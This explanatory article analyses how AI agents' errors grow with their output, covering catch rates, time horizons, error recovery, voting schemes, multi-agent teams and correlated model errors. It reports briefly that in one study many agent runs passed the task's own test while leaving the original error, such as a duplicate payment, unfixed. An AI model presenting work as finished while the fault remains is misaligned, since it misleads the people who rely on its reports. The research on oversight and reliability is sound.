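# How AI agents' errors grow with their output, and what checking does to quality and risk

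## What does it mean for errors to grow as fast as output?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or sending messages. A control program runs the model in a loop, giving it the task and the history of the work so far at each turn. The model then either picks the next tool or decides that the task is complete. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policy rules for agents, a user asks for a bank transfer that he mentioned in an earlier email, and the agent can read the email with one tool and move the money with another. Definitions of an agent still vary. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, whereas *ASTELD* (2026) requires an autonomous agent to plan, use tools, keep a lasting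 record of its work and act without a person's approval at each step. An agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's because the agent acts without approval. Its wrong step may already have changed a file or sent a payment before anyone reviews it, whereas a person can read a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it.

Agents can raise throughput (N), the number of pieces of work finished in a given time, because they work fast and one person can run several at once. If a firm triples its throughput and its errors also triple, errors have grown as fast as output. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. An error elasticity of 1 means that errors and output grow at the same rate. Above 1, errors grow faster than output, and between 0 and 1 they grow more slowly.

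An agent's work usually goes through some validation, meaning any check of the work before it takes effect. A program can run tests on new code, a second language model can read a draft for mistakes, or a person can review the work. A guardrail is an automatic rule or classifier that blocks or holds an agent's action while the agent is still working. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where agents can only propose changes in a format that a program validates, and cannot write to the live database or publish a page.

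Most field measurements come from software development, which has its own names for these stages. A person or agent who wants to change a project's code submits the proposed change for review as a pull request, or PR. Automatic tests run on the PR, a reviewer may read it, and a developer then merges it into the project. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can undo it with another change, called a revert. Researchers often use reverts as a rough sign of defects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly PRs per active developer at one software company rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while AI tools were spreading there.

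### Errors made and errors released

The phrase "the agent's errors" can refer to several quantities that move separately. The error rate (e) is the share of finished pieces that contain an error before any check. The error count is the number of errors in a given time, N × e, and it can rise while the error rate falls. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches users. How many escape depends on the catch rate (d), the share of faulty pieces that checks stop before release. The expected number is

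escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d)

If a team finishes 100 pieces of work a week, 5% of them are faulty, and its checks catch 80% of the faulty ones, it makes 5 errors a week, catches 4 and releases 1 (100 × 0.05 × 0.2). *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the same three quantities for patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive more AI-assisted submissions than their reviewers can read. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the chance that a single delivered piece contains a defect as e × (1 − d), where e is the error rate and d is the share of errors caught. It defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation.

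The formula simplifies by treating each piece as either faulty or sound, and by giving a misspelt label the same weight as a payment to the wrong account. It also assumes that the team drops or properly repairs everything the checks catch. And d is an average over the errors that occur, so it can fall if the agent starts making mistakes that are harder to see, even if the reviewers are just as careful as before.

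### Splitting the elasticity

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln(escaped errors) = ln N + ln e + ln(1 − d). Differentiating each part with respect to ln N gives the elasticities:

elasticity of escaped errors = 1 + elasticity of e + elasticity of (1 − d)

The 1 stands for volume. If the agent's accuracy and the checks stay the same, three times the work brings three times the escaped errors. The elasticity of e captures changes in accuracy as throughput grows. It is negative if the agent errs less often, perhaps because the firm has moved to a better model, and positive if the firm uses its new capacity to give the agent harder work. The elasticity of (1 − d), the miss rate, captures changes in the strength of the checks. It is positive when they weaken as volume rises, for example because reviewing time is limited. In an illustration from *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan,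 2026), doubling the volume cuts the share of work that gets any check from 60% to 40%, although the work is no less reliable.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. For a change as large as a tripling, the average elasticity is the logarithm of the growth factor for escaped errors divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for output.

| Case | N per week | e | d | Errors made | Caught | Escaped | Average elasticity of escaped errors |
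|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | |
| Output triples, nothing else changes | 300 | 5% | 80% | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Output triples, checks weaken | 300 | 5% | 60% | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1.63 |
| Output triples, error rate halves | 300 | 2.5% | 80% | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Output triples, error rate halves, checks weaken | 300 | 2.5% | 60% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |

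When output triples and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, escaped errors rise from 1 to 6 a week, although the agent is exactly as accurate as before. Volume contributes 1 to the elasticity, accuracy contributes nothing, and the weaker checks contribute the remaining 0.63. The fall in the catch rate doubles the share of errors that reach users, from 20% to 40%. A fall from 98% to 96% would also double that share, so a drop of a few percentage points increases escaped errors proportionally more when the checks are strong than when they are weak.

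If the team in the example halves its error rate and its checks still catch 80% of errors, the elasticity falls to 0.37, but escaped errors still rise from 1 to 1.5 a week. Naito describes a review agency with the same proportions, where applications triple, better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half. An elasticity below 1 means that the average released piece has become safer, but the total number of escaped errors falls only if the elasticity is below 0. To stay at one escaped error a week with three times the output, the team would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 1.7%, or raise its catch rate from 80% to about 93%.

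The choice between the two standards depends on who bears the harm. A customer who buys one piece of work cares about the chance that it is faulty, and an elasticity of 1 leaves that chance unchanged. Naito argues that where single errors can cause severe or irreversible damage, what society will tolerate depends on the absolute number of consequential failures. Both standards are defensible, and much of the disagreement over whether agents have "made quality worse" comes from people applying different standards to the same figures.

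The formula doesn't explain why e or d changes. In practice the two are likely to move together, because people adjust their checking to what they expect to find. Lijo models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time an escaped defect would take to deal with. As the agent improves, this worker checks less, by just enough to keep the share of delivered work with a defect constant, until the agent is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. If defects take a mean of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with after release, that share is about 0.85%. This means 0.85 escaped defects a week at 100 pieces and about 2.5 at 300, so escaped defects grow in proportion to output (an elasticity of 1) even as the agent improves. The exact offset depends on Lijo's assumptions about how long defects take to find, and under other assumptions the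 share drifts somewhat.

A worker who misjudges the agent does worse than that. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked draft briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The drafting model was no less accurate, so the whole increase came from the drop in checking. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how people would behave.

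### Counts, rates and denominators

A count of errors is not enough to judge quality without the amount of work done. Six escaped errors in a week is an error rate of 2% if there were 300 pieces of work, and 10% if there were 60. If errors rise from one to three while output triples, quality has not declined. A list of incidents from a firm that has just adopted agents therefore cannot show that the agents are careless unless it also gives the amount of work they did and a comparable error rate from before.

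An error rate without a count misleads in the other direction, because it can fall when only output has grown. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) shows this in a simulation of software teams that adopt AI. Better systems for releasing and rolling back changes took 4.7 percentage points off the AI-related rise in failures per release by spreading a similar number of failures over more releases, yet they added 0.22 failures a week. Better automated tests removed 0.32 failures a week but raised the failure rate by 0.7 points, because the team needed fewer repair releases and the remaining failures made up a larger share of the total. These values are simulated, but the same arithmetic applies to any team that reports only a ratio.

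The size of a "piece" also has to stay the same. Suppose an agent splits the work of 100 changes into 300 smaller ones that contain the same five errors. N triples, e falls from 5% to 1.7%, and the elasticity of the error count appears to be 0, although the work and its errors are the same. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, makes this complaint about counts of PRs and proposes counting a change as output only once it has passed the tests, reviews and security checks that its type requires. That guards against counting unusable drafts but doesn't prevent splitting, and errors that escape all the checks still have to be counted separately. Pieces can also grow. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so an unchanged error rate per PR would have meant fewer errors per line.

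### Observed errors are not all errors

A firm sees the errors that its checks catch, N × e × d, and the escaped errors that later come to light, but it does not see e or d directly. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which can mislead them. In the example with weakening checks, caught errors rise from 4 to 9 a week, but output triples, so caught errors per 100 pieces fall from 4 to 3. A manager who tracked the defects found in review would conclude that quality was improving, even though six times as many errors were reaching users.

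Records from after release also have gaps. Gan notes that the numbers of reverts, incidents and complaints depend on how often problems occur, whether and how fast someone detects them, and whether anyone then takes formal action. Delay matters most while output is growing quickly: if complaints arrive a month late and output doubles every month, dividing this month's complaints by this month's output gives half the true rate. Gan and colleagues estimate that PRs per developer rose 1.8 times with AI use and reverts only 1.4 times, and they take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that growing volume dilutes the share of reverts and that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Some recorded errors are false alarms. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study, reports "defects" that turned out to be faults in the test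 rather than the product.

A better estimate comes from closely examining a random sample of finished work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies do this with pull requests and other research outputs, and that they record how severe each defect was and whether it was found in review, before release or afterwards. Lijo adds that auditors should not know which work had AI help, and should examine work done without it in the same way. These audits need large samples. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is at most 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors in any of them. Auditors also miss errors, and Chan and colleagues caution that existing detection methods may be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

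Measuring the catch rate, d, requires a different test, and Naito suggests periodic audits that insert known errors. If reviewers in the example found 12 of 20 planted errors, the team could estimate d at 60%, and its 9 caught errors would then imply that about 15 were made and 6 escaped. The estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for d would also be wide, from roughly 36% to 81%, so between 2 and 16 errors could be escaping each week.

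## Do errors build up as one agent works for longer?

The error rate e depends partly on how long each piece of work is. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, every step has to be right, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then it completes a piece of n steps correctly with probability s^n. At s = 0.99, a 10-step piece is right 90% of the time and a 100-step piece only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so e rises from 10% to 63% with no change in accuracy per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in accuracy per step compound too. Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of work that the agent completes correctly half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

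Errors compound like this only when the steps depend on each other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a page of test results from the research organisation METR, counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. An agent that gets 99% of such problems right will get about 990 right and ten wrong. Giving agents more pieces of work of the same length therefore doesn't change e, but a firm that gives them longer pieces should expect e to rise.

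The formula assumes that steps fail independently, so a mistake at step 5 doesn't change the chance of a mistake at step 6, and that no mistake is ever repaired. Both assumptions can be false for agents. A wrong figure early in a spreadsheet can spoil everything calculated from it, and when a program crashes, the agent has a chance to fix it.

### A constant chance of failure

It is often unclear what counts as one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person would need for the task, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

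S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is s^n with minutes in place of steps, and T50 acts as a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The proposal predicts how far the length must shrink for the agent to be more reliable. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

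so an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For 99% success the tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter.

METR publishes both lengths, which it calls the 50% and 80% time horizons. It pays skilled people to do many of its tasks and times them, estimates the human time for the rest, and runs each agent several times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads the two horizons off it. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

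The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.322 × 289 minutes, or about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value. The prediction was much closer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote. For o3 and GPT-5, the gap between prediction and measurement falls between those two cases, based on figures tdko relayed in a forum post.

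| Model | METR task suite | 50% horizon (min) | 80% horizon, measured (min) | 80% horizon, predicted (min) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | old | 59 | 15 | 19 | 0.25 |
| o3 | old | 92 | 20 | 30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | old | 137 | 25 | 44 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 289 | 27 | 93 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 719 | about 70 | 231 | 0.10 |

Newer data do not fit a constant hazard any better. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. That figure includes a correction that raised it by 9%, which implies about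 70 minutes before the correction. The newest models do not provide a cleaner test, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why the prediction misses

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and this alone can produce the gap. If an agent had a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, its hazard would be constant within every task. Yet across all the tasks it would succeed 80% of the time at 27 minutes and 50% of the time at 289 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. This is because tasks of both lengths include many that the agent is bad at and many that it handles well. Ord anticipated this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

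METR's repeated runs confirm that tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

The curve-fitting also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, and the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the Opus 4.6 data with every task under 15 minutes marked as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was above 0.2. Errors in the human completion times distort the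 horizons in the same directions. METR's rough correction for those errors gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

The test is therefore weaker than it looks in the table. The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the old suite was also wide, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The constant hazard fits these curves poorly, but part of the misfit comes from the curves themselves.

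Another possibility is that the hazard really falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which the hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant hazard, though Ord was still puzzled by the size of the gap between that model's 50% and 80% horizons.

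Mixed difficulty among tasks also produces a Weibull curve with k below 1, so such a curve does not show that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling, constant or rising hazard can produce the same horizon curve when that curve is shallow enough, as most of METR's are. Zhao then uses repeated runs of the same task to tell the three apart. If the hazard is constant, two runs of one task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once on the longer task. If the hazard falls within tasks, the chance that both runs succeed will instead match that of a single task more than twice as long, and if it rises, one less than twice as long.

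Zhao found no model for which the matching length was clearly more than double. It was clearly less than double for all five leading models on the old suite, even when he compared only runs launched at different times. On the new suite, it was clearly less than double for three of the five leading models he could test this way, but for none of ten models when he used only tasks with measured human times. His method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even then, a length below double could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that task difficulty grows faster than the human time required. Separating these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths. METR's data show that agents fail longer tasks more often, but not whether they become more error-prone as they work.

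The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and its whole suite has only 228.

### When the agent repairs its mistakes

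The simplest way to model recovery is to assume that the agent immediately notices and repairs a fixed share c of its mistakes. If the chance of a mistake at each step is q, the success rate over n steps becomes (1 − q(1 − c))^n, which still falls exponentially as n grows, but more slowly than without repairs. With q = 1%, repairing 80% of mistakes raises the success rate of a 100-step task from 37% to 82%.

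Agents can also notice a mistake later, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the work is either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability q, and if it is off track the agent repairs it with probability r. The chance that it is on track after n steps is

r/(q + r) + [q/(q + r)] × (1 − q − r)^n

The second term shrinks toward zero, so success levels off at r/(q + r) instead of falling to zero. With q = 1% and r = 10%, that level is 91%. But some mistakes cannot be undone. In the last column of the table, one mistake in five is permanent, and success keeps falling by about 0.2% per step after the early losses.

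| Steps | No repair | Repair, all mistakes fixable | Repair, one mistake in five permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 77% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 91% | 37% |

Recovery makes the success curve drop quickly at first and slowly later, which looks like a falling hazard. Ord suggested that better recovery could explain why people's success rates fall more slowly than agents' on long tasks, although a mix of more and less able people would have the same effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in agents' horizons primarily to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

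*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how often agents recover from errors. The researchers collected 129 errors that ten AI models had made in simulated work such as telecom support, banking and managing personal apps. None of the errors was planted. The researchers restored each situation as it stood just after the error and had 12 models continue from there. Many such errors produce no warning. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the action succeeded. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error without damaging anything else, finish the task and, if there was a user to talk to, tell the user about the error.

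| Help given to the agent | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best, although it was tested on only 75 of the errors. Telling most of the other models that an error existed, or where it was, made almost no difference. If an agent immediately repaired 21% of its mistakes, a 100-step task with a 1% error rate per step would succeed 45% of the time, compared with 37% with no repair. If it repaired 43%, the task would succeed 56% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because the 129 errors were selected and are not a sample of the mistakes agents make in ordinary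 work. Agents probably repair more of the mistakes that cause an obvious failure, such as a crash.

Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 had none. They could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. No model corrected 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix. In 30 episodes, the researchers analysed each action to find when repair became impossible. They could identify that moment in nine, and it was always the wrong action itself. Fourteen other errors were still fixable at the end. Noticing mistakes sooner would help with those fourteen, but only preventing the action would help with the nine.

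Finishing the task did not reliably show that an agent had repaired its mistake. In the simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Some repairs were also temporary. In one of the three test environments, 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

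### When earlier mistakes stay in view

At each turn, the model receives a history that includes its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so they only had to carry it out, and found that models made errors more often when the context already contained their own errors. The length of the context did not fully explain the effect. Using a larger model did not remove it, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it.

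This effect means that an agent's steps are not independent, because one mistake makes later ones more likely. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% after it. The chance of 100 flawless steps is still 37%, because the effect only begins after a mistake. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5, so the effect matters little when a single mistake ruins the task and a good deal when someone has to find and repair each one. The 5% is invented, and a controlled test can show that the effect exists without showing how large it is in ordinary office or software work.

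### Small steps with a vote at each

Splitting a long task into small steps lets a system stop mistakes before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that breaks a task into single steps and asks a language model for each step several times. It accepts an answer only when that answer leads every other by a set number of votes. MAKER completed a million steps with no observed errors, and *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites this as evidence that checking each small step can keep errors from accumulating.

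The gain from voting is large if the samples err independently. With two possible answers, one of which the model picks correctly with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, requiring a two-vote lead reduces the chance that the wrong answer wins to about 1 in 10,000. A 100-step task then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 37%, with about twice as many model calls. A four-vote lead gives the same 99% success rate over a million steps, with about four calls per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps. According to the MAKER paper, a practical lead is still enough when the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong.

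The million-step task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). A simple rule gives the right move at every point, so the steps are known in advance and each has one right answer. The system can also compare proposed moves before making any of them. Copying a long list of records into a database has some of the same features.

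Voting among samples from the same model fails at steps where the model is usually wrong. If it picks the right answer only 40% of the time at some step, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of getting that step right to about 16%, and one such step is enough to spoil the whole chain. Much professional work also cannot be divided into steps in advance. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

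## What happens to errors when many agents work in parallel?

When agents work on separate jobs, expected errors grow in proportion to the number of jobs (an elasticity of 1), whether one agent does the jobs in turn or 100 agents do them at once. This assumes the agents don't interfere with each other, for example by editing the same file. When several agents share one job, errors can grow faster because one agent may build on another's mistake, or more slowly because one may correct it.

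### Many agents on one job

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements. They tested 260 of the 270 possible combinations, because Anthropic withdrew one model before they could run it on two benchmarks.

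In the simplest arrangement, a single agent did the whole task. In an independent team, three agents worked without contact, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, a coordinator agent assigned work to three other agents and cross-checked their results before combining them. In a decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct communication between agents.

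Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, the same instructions and the same limit on the total text its agents could generate while reasoning, so each member of a team could generate less than a single agent working alone. The comparison therefore tests whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents. A firm that adds agents and pays for the extra reasoning might see different results.

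| Benchmark | Kind of task | Success rate, one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
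| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The last two columns give relative changes in the success rate. On the finance tasks, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, so the failure rate fell from 65.1% to 36.9%. On the planning tasks, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, so the failure rate almost doubled. The average change across all the benchmarks and team types was −0.3%. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each model attempted only 20 tasks and the typical margin of error was ±20 percentage points.

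The finance tasks divide naturally, since one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations. In PlanCraft, which is set in the game Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although only the third had any real work to do. The team used much of its budget on messages.

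Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests, because the interaction between single-agent success and team size was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when their regression allowed for results on the same benchmark being related. The effect of using independent teams also varies among newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, an independent team of GPT-5.2 agents did 22% worse than one agent, while teams of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash did 11% and 6% better.

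### What the 17.2× figure measures

The same study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This sounds as if an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, but the paper has two measures of amplification. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they list imply 1.18 for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid teams, 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised ones.

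The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the text of the agents' run records, or traces, to estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1 on the same measure.

The meaning of the trace-level figure is not entirely clear. It can't be a multiple of all the work done, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent. The paper's error classification also shows no coordination failures in independent teams, whose members never communicate, yet these teams have the highest trace-level score.

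A simple limit shows why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure probabilities. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers a job with n parts, each done by a different agent that errs with probability p. If one wrong part spoils the job, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. Dividing by p, the probability that one agent fails, shows that amplification is at most n. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

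With three agents and p = 10%, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A coordinator that catches half the errors reduces this to 14.3%, or 1.43 times as often. The independent teams in the experiments also had three agents, so under this model they could fail at most 3 times as often as one agent. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Banu, who used an earlier version of the study, also warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as literal values in the theorem.

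This model compares a team that does n parts with an agent that does one, so the amplification comes from the number of parts. A single agent that did all n parts, with the same error rate on each, would fail as often as the unchecked team. Splitting a job adds errors only if the agents do their parts worse than a single agent would, perhaps because they lack information that another agent has.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether trace-level amplification helps predict success, using a regression that included cost, communication and task difficulty. They found no significant effect (coefficient 0.014, 95% interval −0.047 to 0.074). This is weak evidence either way, because the 260 data points contain only five different amplification values, one for each arrangement across all models and benchmarks. The interaction between amplification and single-agent success was significant on its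 own, but not after they corrected for testing 19 coefficients.

### Correcting mistakes and passing them on

Agents can catch some of each other's mistakes. In the same experiments, teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest on the finance tasks, at 31.4%, where agents could compare structured figures. Coordinators helped most with omissions, in which an agent overlooks something established earlier in the task. Centralised teams had an omission rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

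More communication did not always help. Hybrid teams accumulated calculation errors more often than centralised ones (26.4% compared with 18.3%), as rounding errors passed from agent to agent. They also had more coordination failures, in which agents misread messages or clashed over who should do what (12.4% compared with 1.8%). Making fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time on average, and single agents 46.6%.

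Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that larger models were worse at correcting each other. They had four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, take turns judging invented credit applications. Each agent saw the earlier judgements, and the last agent made the final decision. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

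The researchers interpret this as later agents deferring to the first. But all four agents in a run were copies of one model, so they could have made the same mistakes and agreed even if each had decided alone. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The study also used older open models, and a fixed scoring formula determined which decisions counted as correct.

### How often models make the same mistake

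When several models, or copies of one model, make mistakes on the same items, those mistakes don't cancel out. These shared errors limit how much a team gains from voting. They also weaken checks in which a model reviews work by the same or a similar model, because an agent can't reliably correct a mistake that it would make itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Matches were more common between models from the same company or with the same underlying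 design. They were also more common between more accurate models, even when the companies and designs differed.

These percentages cover only the cases where both models are wrong, and don't measure how often that happens. A correlation between errors on the same items measures the overlap more directly. It is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if their errors match perfectly. Several papers report such correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used numerical estimates, *Hidden Clones* (2026) used questions about images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models on maths, science and general knowledge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better.

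| Task | Source | Same model or family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Questions about images | *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Mixed academic questions | Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder academic questions | Chen | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Forecasts | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | | 0.77 |
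| Judging answers, leading models | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.40 | 0.42 |

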